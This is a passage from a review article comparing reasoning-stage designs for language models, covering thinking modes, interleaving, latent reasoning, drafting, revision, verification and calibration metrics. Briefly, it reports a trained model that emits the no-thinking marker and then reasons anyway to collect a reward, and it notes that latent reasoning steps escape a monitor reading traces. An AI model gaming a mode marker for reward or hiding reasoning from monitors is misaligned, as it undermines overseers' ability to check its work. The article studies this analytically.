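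Shortening the trace on all questions works less well. Aggarwal and colleagues tried six combinations of a model and a method for reducing thinking, and five lost accuracy on the hard half. The worst was Qwen3-8B with L1, which trains a model to keep to a set length. This combination used 65 percent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 47.7 to 34.6 percent. The exception, AdaptThink, cut thinking tokens on easy questions by 82 percent and gained 1.8 points on hard ones.

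### Newer hybrids, and what "off" means

Comparisons from 2026 extend this to tasks very different from competition mathematics, and on these tasks thinking often changes nothing. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had three hybrid models predict individual people's survey answers from socio-economic data about them. Switching thinking on changed accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and made each prediction take 3 to 21 times as long. It also brought the spread of the predictions closer to the spread among real people, most clearly for Gemma 4, so researchers who care about the whole distribution of answers might still want thinking on.

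*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models gave weight to sources that sounded methodical, whether or not their statistics were possible. In three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B, the study's score for sources with impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of the score for sources with valid ones, both with thinking on and with it off. More room to deliberate evidently doesn't help if the model doesn't check the numbers.

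Thinking can hurt performance on character-level tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example, while turning thinking on or off made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks where its scores were already near the maximum. The study's explanation is that the reasoning trace adds variation in surface format, which distorts an operation the model can already do. This is plausible for tasks where one wrong character makes the answer wrong, but comparing the two modes isn't enough to rule out other causes.

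Models often still reason in their output when thinking is turned off, although all such comparisons assume they don't. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted reflective words in the output of Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model with thinking turned off, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On MATH500, the hybrid produced 113 reflective words and the chat model produced none. On AIME 2024, the hybrid's output was nearly three times as long as the chat model's.

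Training can make models more likely to reason in responses marked as non-thinking. Some developers train hybrid models, which can answer with or without thinking, by rewarding correct answers more when they come without thinking. They tell the two modes apart by the first token. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) examined AutoThink, a model trained this way, after its first stage of training. The model had learned to open with the marker for no thinking and then think anyway. On AIME 2024, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses.

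*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning often go on reasoning when told to skip it, while models that learned by imitating reasoning traces comply. The NoThinking and AdaptThink experiments both used models trained by imitation, so telling a model to skip its reasoning may not work for every reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues checked for hidden thinking by searching their no-thinking responses for words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with such words rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent, too little to explain the model's accuracy.

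A mode switch that fails in this way has some benefit for oversight, since the exploration appears in text that everyone can read. But a developer who measures "accuracy without reasoning" by turning thinking off will overestimate it. *Think Fast* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which models must answer with no written reasoning. It measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail at it. DeepSeek V3 and V3.2 scored nearly the same, although V3.2 had more than 50 times as much reinforcement learning. In this pair at least, reasoning training improved performance with written steps but barely changed performance without them, as one would expect from the serial-computation argument.

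### Showing parts of the answer early

The experiments so far keep or drop the whole exploratory stage. In *When to Think, When to Speak*, Wei and colleagues instead break it up. Their design, Side-by-Side interleaving, gives the model two actions, think and speak, and lets it alternate between them. After $k$ steps there are two records:

$$\Sigma_k = (x,\, r,\, a) \qquad\qquad \Gamma_k = a$$

The private context $\Sigma_k$ contains the question $x$, all the reasoning $r$ so far and everything the model has said to the user, $a$. The public transcript $\Gamma_k$ contains only $a$. The model conditions its next token on $\Sigma_k$. The user sees only $\Gamma_k$, and text added to it is permanent. The reasoning and answer stages therefore share a context, although the user sees only the output of the answer stage.

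The hard part is deciding when something is ready to show. Wei and colleagues took about 330,000 ordinary examples, each with a question, a trace and an answer, and split the trace and the answer into paragraphs. For each point $k$ in the trace, an automatic checker found the longest opening of the answer that the reasoning up to then supports:

$$\ell_k = \max\{\, m : \text{reasoning } 1 \dots k \text{ entails answer paragraphs } 1 \dots m \,\}$$

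They kept $\ell_k$ from decreasing and, wherever it increased, moved the newly supported paragraphs to that point in the text. In the coat example, the model could tell the user that the reduced price is 60 euros as soon as it had worked that out, but it had to go back to thinking about the increase before it could say 75.

They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on the rearranged examples and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. For comparison, they trained the same models in both stages with the usual format, in which all the reasoning comes first. AIME25 is the 2025 edition of the mathematics exam, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

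| Stage of training | 4B, AIME25 | 4B, GPQA | 30B, AIME25 | 30B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.3 | 55.9 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| Usual format, fine-tuned | 62.9 | 17.2 | 76.9 | 26.1 |
| Interleaved, fine-tuned | 38.3 | 13.8 | 50.8 | 23.1 |
| Usual format, after reinforcement learning | 73.8 | 19.0 | 80.6 | 51.4 |
| Interleaved, after reinforcement learning | 80.0 | 49.3 | 79.2 | 57.1 |

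With 4 billion parameters, the interleaved model scored 6.2 points higher on AIME25 than the comparison model, but with 30 billion it scored 1.4 points lower. The exam has 30 problems, so the first difference is about two problems and the second is less than half of one.

Extra training also confounds the comparison. Fine-tuning on the new format had cut accuracy so badly that Wei and colleagues gave the interleaved models 120 extra steps of reinforcement learning to recover. At the earlier checkpoint they label "recovery", the interleaved models scored 69.4 and 76.0, below the final scores of the usual format at both sizes. The 4-billion-parameter interleaved model took the lead only after that checkpoint. A fair test would have given the usual-format model the same extra steps.

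Both kinds of training, which used mostly mathematics, made the models worse at the science questions in GPQA, so the interleaved format's advantage there reflects only a smaller decline. The original models also scored higher than both trained versions on LiveCodeBench and on a test of rule-based puzzles.

Interleaving clearly shortens the wait between visible updates. The average gap fell from 21,316 to 8,519 tokens in the smaller model, and from 16,709 to 13,829 in the larger. The smaller model lost no accuracy, so a model can apparently commit to parts of its answer early if it has learned to hold back the parts it hasn't worked out. However, reinforcement learning reduced interleaving in the smaller model, whose average number of reasoning blocks per response fell from 6.0 to 3.7 over the first 400 steps.

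The entailment rule shaped only the training examples. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning so far supports what it says, and nothing checks this when the finished model speaks. Wei and colleagues leave unsupported early disclosures for later study. Until someone measures how often they occur, users shouldn't assume that an early update has been checked.

### Answering first

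In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it, and compared this with asking for the answer alone. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, accuracy was higher with the instruction to justify in 99 of the 117 combinations of model and benchmark. On AMC 8, a mathematics competition for younger pupils, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 19.8 to 28.7 percent.

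The model writes the answer before the justification, so only the instruction to justify it can have caused the difference. Sin and colleagues argue that models partly prepare later text in advance, so a model that is about to justify an answer computes the answer differently. They also tested other instructions for what to do after answering. On GPQA, average accuracy was 35.9 percent when the models had to justify the answer, 34.5 percent when they had to give their confidence, and 32.6 percent when they had to summarise. That order fits the explanation, but the 1.4-point gap between justifying and rating confidence is weak evidence for an effect specific to reasoning.

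Their training experiment provides stronger evidence. They fine-tuned ten models on justifications of known answers and excluded the answer tokens from the loss. Accuracy was still higher than with plain direct answering in 91 percent of the combinations they tested. Evidently, training a model to write the justification that follows an answer can change which answer it gives.

These results don't show that answering first works as well as reasoning first, and the study doesn't compare the two as alternatives. On GSM8K, justifying the answer afterwards raised accuracy from 34.3 to 35.8 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 46.7 to 47.7 percent for Qwen3.5-27B. The much smaller DeepSeek model in the AdaptThink experiments scored 85.1 percent with an empty thinking block, because it could still write its steps before the answer. The models and their training differ, but it is hard to explain such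 a large gap without the steps. In the original chain-of-thought experiments of 2022, Google's LaMDA gained nothing from giving its reasoning after the answer.

Post-Reasoning also does not isolate the harm of premature commitment, because in both of its conditions the model answers before writing out any computation. A proper test would have the model do the same amount of work in both conditions but state a provisional answer early in only one.

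### Exploring without text

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, move the start of the exploration out of language. With LaTER, the model feeds its last internal state straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a token first:

$$e_{s+1} = W_a h_s$$

Here $h_s$ is the final layer's state at step $s$, and $W_a$ is a matrix that converts it into the form the network takes as input. The model takes several of these latent steps, then switches to ordinary written reasoning with their results still in memory. The idea is that a state can represent several possibilities at once, while a token represents only one, and that exact checking is better done in writing.

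The timing of the switch affected accuracy. With a fixed number of latent steps, Qwen3-14B solved at most 63.3 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 70.0 percent for ordinary reasoning. Li and colleagues then had the model switch as soon as its next-token distribution became very uncertain, or when the most likely next token was one that ends a text. With this rule and no training, the model reached 73.3 percent and used about a third fewer tokens.

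That is one more problem out of 30. Across three models and seven benchmarks, the untrained version raised accuracy in nine cases, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in three. OLMo3-32B-Think, for example, fell from 97.6 to 93.6 percent on MATH-500. Token use fell much more consistently.

Qwen3-14B did better after fine-tuning on 69,745 examples with a latent segment, reaching 80.0 percent on AIME 2025. A control trained on the same examples without the latent segment reached 73.3 percent, so the latent steps seem to account for two of the three extra problems solved. The control is the best feature of the study, because without it the obvious explanation for the gain would be shorter and cleaner training traces.

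The latent segments in the training data averaged only 41 steps, and the trained model still used more than 10,000 tokens per AIME problem. Nearly all of the reasoning is therefore still written out, and a monitor that reads the raw trace would see most of it. It would miss the opening, where the model may settle on an approach. Only someone with access to the internal activations could examine that part.

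### Chat and creative writing

In the main experiments, another language model judges writing such as letters of complaint and short stories, because a program can't mark them the way it can mark a mathematics answer.

*Thinking LLMs* (2024), from researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, was an early attempt to extend thinking to general instructions. When they asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write down its thoughts before responding, its win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with those of a reference model, fell from 24.9 to 17.3 percent. With a more specific prompt, which asked for a draft and an evaluation of it, the win rate fell to 16.4 percent.

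They then trained the model to think usefully, using a method called Thought Preference Optimization. For each instruction, the model produced eight outputs, each with a thought and a response. A small reward model scored the responses without seeing the thoughts. Training then made the model more likely to produce the thought and response from the best-scoring output, and less likely to produce those from the worst, so thoughts improved only through the responses they led to. After three rounds the win rate was 52.5 percent, compared with a best of 48.4 percent for a model with the same training but no thoughts. GPT-4 also preferred the thinking model on topics that seem to need little reasoning, such as marketing, health and translation.

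Thinking thus added 4.1 points, while the training alone added more than 20. The 4.1-point gain is also the most favourable figure. In the fourth round, the thinking model fell to 50.8 percent and its lead shrank to 2.4 points.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with long traces and reinforcement learning. For every model they trained to think before responding, they trained a counterpart on the same prompts without the thinking. A reward model built from human preferences scored only the response. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks with thinking and 35.8 without it, and thinking raised the averages of the other models in their main results by 3 to 7 points.

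Thinking lowered some scores in the same paper. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.2 to 80.9 on a creative-writing benchmark and from 17.7 to 15.6 on a test of following precise instructions. These drops were not typical, since five of the six pairs in the main results improved at creative writing. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with an answer key, the thinking version did worse in four of the six pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 72.8 to 67.3. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, the thinking version did better in four of the six pairs.

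Reasoning learned only on subjects like mathematics doesn't help with chat. Bhaskar and colleagues also tested reasoning models trained this way, which scored 10 to 25 points below the team's own models on chat and creative writing. Together with the fall from 24.9 to 17.3 percent in the earlier study, this makes it unlikely that a separate reasoning stage improves writing by itself. The stage helps once the model has learned how to use it for the kind of response it has to give.

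Neither study compared models at equal compute, so some of the gain may come from the extra tokens alone. Some language-model judges also favour longer responses, so the 2024 study penalised length in training and reported a length-corrected win rate. In both studies, the training signal came from a model standing in for human judges, and the final judge may share that model's preferences. The gains were most consistent when a model judged the responses and least consistent on the knowledge tests, which have right answers.

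*Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares 25 configurations of models that handle images and text, with thinking on and off. One model judges whether the answer is right, and another checks the response for four kinds of bad behaviour. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so the obvious equivalent would be a panel of human readers who don't know which version had a thinking stage.

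## Experiments with several passes: drafting, combining and revising

In the experiments described so far, one call produced both the exploration and the answer. Multi-pass systems use several calls, and researchers account for the extra computation in different ways. Some match the total number of tokens, some match the number of calls, and others match only the tokens on the path that leads to the final answer, which roughly determines how long a user waits. A system can outperform its baseline when only the tokens on that path are matched, but do no better than the baseline when total tokens are matched.

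### Choosing a plan before solving

In the Explore-Execute Chain, Yang and colleagues train a model to write a short plan for a question and then a solution that follows it. They warn against training on plans summarised from finished solutions, because the model wrote those solutions from the question alone and can learn to reproduce them without using the plan. This argument isn't conclusive, since a summary still shows which approach its solution takes, but their measurements support it. Training on these plans and their original solutions gave a plan-adherence score of 0.499, compared with 0.998 when they trained on new solutions that the model had written to strictly follow each summarised plan.

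After reinforcement learning that gave extra weight to the plan, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 37.5 percent of AIME 2024. This was 8.7 points more than the baseline, the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and was its largest gain. On AIME 2025 it scored 30.0 percent against the baseline's 30.6, and across seven mathematics benchmarks it averaged 58.4 against 56.5. The two-part format did not help by itself, since the model averaged 55.2 with that format and ordinary reinforcement learning, below the baseline.

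Plans are more useful when a model can choose among several. Because plans are short, the model can write many with little compute, then work out only the one it picks. Yang and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 40.6% | 2,600 |
| Vote over 4 full solutions | 43.9% | 10,200 |
| 16 plans, one picked at random | 45.1% | 9,700 |
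| 16 plans, one picked by the model | 56.4% | 9,700 |
| 16 plans, all worked out, then a vote | 56.9% | 90,400 |

When each method used about 10,000 tokens, picking a plan beat voting by 12.5 points, and nearly all of that gain, about 11 points, came from the picking. Having more plans can't improve a random pick, yet its accuracy rose from 43.2 to 45.8 percent as the number of plans went from 4 to 32, so differences this small in the table mean little. The 11-point gain is much larger, but it comes from 30 problems and a model with its thinking mode off, and Yang and colleagues say the design does not yet suit models with long reasoning traces.

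### Voting and combining drafts

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several complete solutions and takes the most common final answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7 percent with one response to 82.5 percent with three and 88.2 percent with nine.

Voting amplifies errors when correct solutions are in the minority, as *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out. It also requires answers that software can compare. Two correct programs rarely match, so *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), on competitive programming, has the model judge each candidate instead. A synthesis stage that reads the drafts and writes a new answer might avoid both problems.

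*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) tested a multi-pass design called Parallel-Distill-Refine. The model writes several drafts in separate calls. The software strips out the thinking and keeps the solutions, and another call condenses them into a short workspace listing agreements, contradictions and open questions. The next round of drafts starts from only the question and this workspace. The last round produces a single answer.

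On AIME 2024, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9 percent with one long trace, 81.5 percent when it repeatedly refined one solution, and 86.7 percent with Parallel-Distill-Refine. Madaan and colleagues allowed each method about 49,000 tokens on the path to the answer, but they capped each call at 26,624 tokens, so the one long trace could not have used its full allowance. The count for the parallel method also leaves out the discarded drafts. When they counted every token on Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave both multi-pass methods 442,000 tokens, the parallel method scored 90.6 percent and repeated refinement scored 90.4 percent.

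Parallel drafting therefore did not improve accuracy, but it saved time because its path to the answer was only 172,000 tokens long. Saving time can matter a great deal in practice. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) treats a time limit as a basic constraint, because using extra compute to lengthen a single chain cannot shorten the wait.

Accuracy depended on what the workspace contained. On AIME 2025, with the largest thinking budget, o3-mini scored 83.5 percent when it worked from a written summary of all the drafts and 72.1 percent when it worked from two drafts picked at random. Gemini scored 87.7 and 79.6 percent. When Madaan and colleagues included only wrong drafts, accuracy dropped sharply, especially for o3-mini, so starting a new call does not avoid an early mistake if its input contains that mistake.

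In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) repeat the combining step many times. Their method starts with 16 solutions. The model writes each solution in the next generation by reading four randomly chosen solutions and improving on them, and this continues for ten rounds. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two mathematics competitions, a programming benchmark and a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

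| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| One solution, revised for ten rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

The vote is the most informative comparison because it also used 160 generated solutions. Combining still took slightly more compute, since each call also had to read four earlier solutions. Revising one solution used only about a sixteenth as many calls. Voting did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, though Venkatraman and colleagues ran that test only once. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its synthesis method beat voting on eight of nine datasets, all except a multiple-choice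 medical exam.

On the mathematics tests used by Venkatraman and colleagues, combining solutions was in effect a slow form of selection, because it mostly spread correct answers that were already there and rarely found new ones. The chance that at least one of the 16 solutions was right stayed fairly level from round to round, while the accuracy of the average solution climbed towards it. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues that plain selection can do as well as synthesis, and cites an earlier finding that synthesised answers often just copy one of the drafts.

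Reading the drafts can recover work that is lost in a vote, such as a correct derivation that ran out of tokens before its last line. *ReSolve* (2026) has the same model read and extend existing derivations when the drafts disagree or lack an answer, and counts this reading toward its budget. The study isolated the contribution of the derivations by using a control in which the model was shown only the final answers. Drawing more samples had a different advantage, because it could supply an answer that none of the existing drafts contained.

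Combining drafts into a new answer can also remove a way to verify it. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual grid puzzles in which a judge may combine parts of several flawed candidates. The judge draws the new grid directly instead of writing code for it, so the system can't verify the grid with a program, as it can with coded solutions.

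Venkatraman and colleagues tested their method on the same puzzles, where it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8 to 59.3 percent. Google does not release that model's raw traces, so the combining calls used summaries instead. The summaries evidently keep enough of the exploration to be useful to a later stage, even if a human overseer would want more.

Models also need training to combine drafts well. In four of five tests, Recursive Self-Aggregation was less accurate after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it. Training that included sets of drafts to combine gave higher accuracy than ordinary training in all five. Madaan and colleagues devoted half of each training batch to their own procedure, Parallel-Distill-Refine. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score with the procedure from 75.8 to 79.2 percent on AIME 2024.

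### Revising with and without an outside check

Self-Refine (2023) has a model criticise its own answer and rewrite it. This brought large gains on tasks judged by preference, such as dialogue and inventing acronyms, but almost none in mathematics, where GPT-4's score rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1 percent, according to the original results as reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026).

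Huang and colleagues found that revision could lower accuracy. They asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent on a multiple-choice test of common sense. Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests because they used the answer key to stop revision once the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent on the common-sense test. This method prevents the model from changing correct answers and lets it keep guessing on the rest, so the gains come more from the answer key than from any skill at correction.

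Huang and colleagues made two further objections to earlier work. First, in one Self-Refine test of writing under constraints, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more fully than the initial prompt did. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full requirements in the initial prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after. Second, they compared voting with debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2 percent.

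Later results are more favourable to revision, though not uniformly. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports gains with and without outside sources, but steadier gains with them. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique to each revision usually helped, most of all in its weakest model, which went from solving none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems to solving two. Madaan and colleagues found that analysing errors before rewriting raised o3-mini from 73.1 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2025 but made little difference to Gemini. The last two comparisons are of revision with and without a critique, so they don't show whether a weak model should revise at all. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller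 models.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models kept wrong answers even after receiving targeted feedback from a critic that had the correct solution. A revision system therefore needs a model that can act on criticism as well as one that can produce it.

The most striking success without outside help comes from Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which demands complete proofs, and turned off web search, code and all other tools. Their pipeline works as follows:

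1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. With a separate prompt, the model checks the proof step by step and writes a bug report, which distinguishes outright errors from gaps in the justification.
3. An optional review removes mistaken complaints from the report.
4. The model corrects the proof, and the checking starts again.
5. The pipeline accepts a proof only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems persist.

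The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. For the baseline, MathArena, an independent evaluation project, had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best. The baseline scores were 31.6 percent for Gemini, 21.4 percent for Grok-4 and 38.1 percent for GPT-5. MathArena also ran the Gemini version of the pipeline on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for Gemini alone.

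The baseline's 32 solutions could use about a million thinking tokens at Gemini's maximum of 32,768 per call. Huang and Yang do not give a token count for their pipeline, which they ran several times per problem, so it is unclear whether it would do better than the baseline at equal compute. They observed that Gemini almost always used up its thinking budget on the first attempt and that the improvement step effectively gave it another. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer serial computation. They describe their checker as quite reliable, but they base this on experience and give no measured error rates.

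Several differences could explain why this study succeeded where those of 2023 failed. The models are much stronger, and they check each step of a proof, whereas the earlier ones had to judge whether a short answer looked right. Requiring five clean checks also makes a flawed proof less likely to pass. The study changes all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects. Its results still refute any general claim that a model can't improve its reasoning without outside feedback.

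### Hiding the draft from the checker

A model that can see its draft while checking it may repeat the draft's claims. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) varied what the model could see while checking. Their model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and revises the draft. In one example, the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final version leaves her out.

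They used Llama 65B on 56 questions that asked for people of a given profession born in a given city.

| Checking method | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Draft visible | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Draft hidden | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, each question in its own call | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Checking worked mainly by deleting names, and it deleted some correct ones too. Hiding the draft raised precision by a further 7 points. On a harder set of 55 list questions, precision was 12 percent without checking, 15 with the draft visible and 21 with it hidden. Giving each question its own call brought no clear further gain in either test. Comparing these versions is a good way to isolate the effect of context because the model and general procedure stay the same, but the question sets are small.

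The approach can't supply facts the model lacks. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the checking stage may confirm a false answer, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

The effect of a fresh context on review by a recent model is less certain. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 items, a mix of code, documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

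| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| The finished piece only | 28.6% |
| The full production history | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| The full history and its own first review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically clear. A second look worked better in a fresh session than in the old one, but a fresh session had no established advantage over a single ordinary review. The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after discovering that most of the recorded findings from one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. The remaining runs are also unverified, so the figures should be treated with some caution. A small effect would be consistent with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot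 for their own errors.

### Solving before formatting

Many applications need answers in a fixed format such as JSON so that other software can read them. Tam and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and that stricter ones generally did more harm. Part of the problem was that on one task, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Letting the model answer freely and converting its answer to the required format in a second call avoided most of the loss.

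The company .txt, which makes software for enforcing formats, disputed this in *Say What You Mean* (2024), arguing that the prompts for the two conditions were not comparable. It reported that, with matched prompts, a small Llama 3 model did slightly better on the same reasoning tasks when the format was enforced. *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise in which the model reasons freely and the software enforces a grammar only within marked parts of the output. On symbolic reasoning tests, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the methods it was compared with. If the benefit comes from reasoning first, a single call that puts the reasoning field before the answer field should capture most of it, and a separate formatting pass is one of several ways to get it.

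Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycle-Aware code generation*, split code generation into stages. The model writes detailed requirements, then a state machine (a formal list of the program's possible states and what moves it between them), then pseudocode, and finally Python. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of four models, one to work in stages and one to go straight to code. The staged versions scored 0.035 to 0.056 higher on CodeBLEU, which measures a program's similarity to a reference program on a scale from 0 to 1.

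Without fine-tuning, the stages helped much less consistently. Three of eight models had higher CodeBLEU scores when they went straight to code, including GPT-3.5, which scored 0.084 higher, and all eight had higher exact-match scores that way. CodeBLEU also favours the staged method, because it doesn't run the program and GPT-4o had written some of the reference programs from pseudocode. A system that goes through pseudocode itself is likely to produce similar code, whether or not that code works better. Unit tests and an equal token budget would make the comparison fairer.

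### How closely the final text follows the exploration

A synthesis stage can stay close to the exploratory text or rewrite it freely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that text survives when the synthesis stage must stay close to it. The system builds persuasive arguments step by step. For each step, a controller selects a theme and a rhetorical form, and the software starts the text with matching words, such as "For example". A final model call turns the steps into a finished argument.

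They generated 1,000 arguments for banning single-use plastics and had GPT-5-mini check each one against the controller's choices. The finished arguments kept the chosen rhetorical form in 96.2 percent of cases, the theme in 93.5 percent and the order of the steps in 87.9 percent. GPT-5-mini found the theme less often in the individual steps, at 87.8 percent. Either the synthesis supplied material that a step had left out, or GPT-5-mini was more lenient with a longer text.

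Synthesis that follows the steps strictly can produce stilted prose, but it gives someone who sees only the finished text a better record of those steps than a looser, more readable version does. However, the steps here were planned to reach a fixed conclusion. A good synthesis of a mathematical trace with false starts has to leave some material out, and following a wrong draft closely would reproduce its errors.

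The controller also made the drafts more varied. On a set of creative prompts at the highest sampling temperature, eight responses fell into an average of 2.4 distinct groups without the controller and 4.9 with it. This variety might also help with problems that have right answers, since several drafts are less useful when they share mistakes, but Bamberger and colleagues tested this only on open-ended writing.

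### Which component carries the gain

Drawing more samples is the most dependable way to improve results, and further gains depend largely on how well the system chooses among them. The clearest evidence is the random-plan control in the Explore-Execute experiments, which changed how the plan was chosen but kept the budget the same. The advantage of parallel sampling with NoThinking also depended on identifying the correct attempt.

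An outside check makes that choice easier. In 2023 experiments, whether revision helped or hurt depended on having one. Stronger models can now do part of the checking themselves, at least when they can inspect a proof line by line. Giving the checker a fresh context has a smaller effect, mostly where it would otherwise copy the draft.

The evidence for staging itself is the weakest. Dividing a response into a plan and a solution lowered average accuracy until training rewarded the division, and parallel drafting followed by synthesis only matched repeated refinement when all tokens were counted. None of these studies gave one uninterrupted pass as many tokens as the multi-pass system, so the prediction that several passes do better only where bad starts cause most of the errors is still untested. For now, a developer with a fixed budget would probably gain more from a better way of choosing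 among drafts than from another stage.

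## Measurements of calibration before and after reasoning

A system that chooses among drafts needs to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong, and so does a person deciding whether to rely on one. The easiest way to get an estimate is to have the model output a confidence score with its answer. Reasoning could make that score better calibrated, because the score can then draw on the reasoning trace as well as the question. It could also make calibration worse, if confidence rises with the length of an argument whether or not the argument is sound.

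### Three ways to score confidence

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort $n$ answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$ and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ in an answer and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

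$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

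Say a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60 percent confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and zero in the second, so ECE is 0.10. In the first bin, each right answer has a squared error of $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one has $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for an average of 0.25. The average in the second bin is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.245. AUROC is about 0.55.

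If the same model instead assigns 65 percent to all 200 answers, ECE drops to zero, because 130 of them are right, and the Brier score improves to 0.2275. But AUROC is then 0.5, so the confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *CALIBER*. A 30-billion-parameter model they trained with one of their comparison methods had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics problems and an AUROC of 0.508.

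### Does more reasoning make models overconfident?

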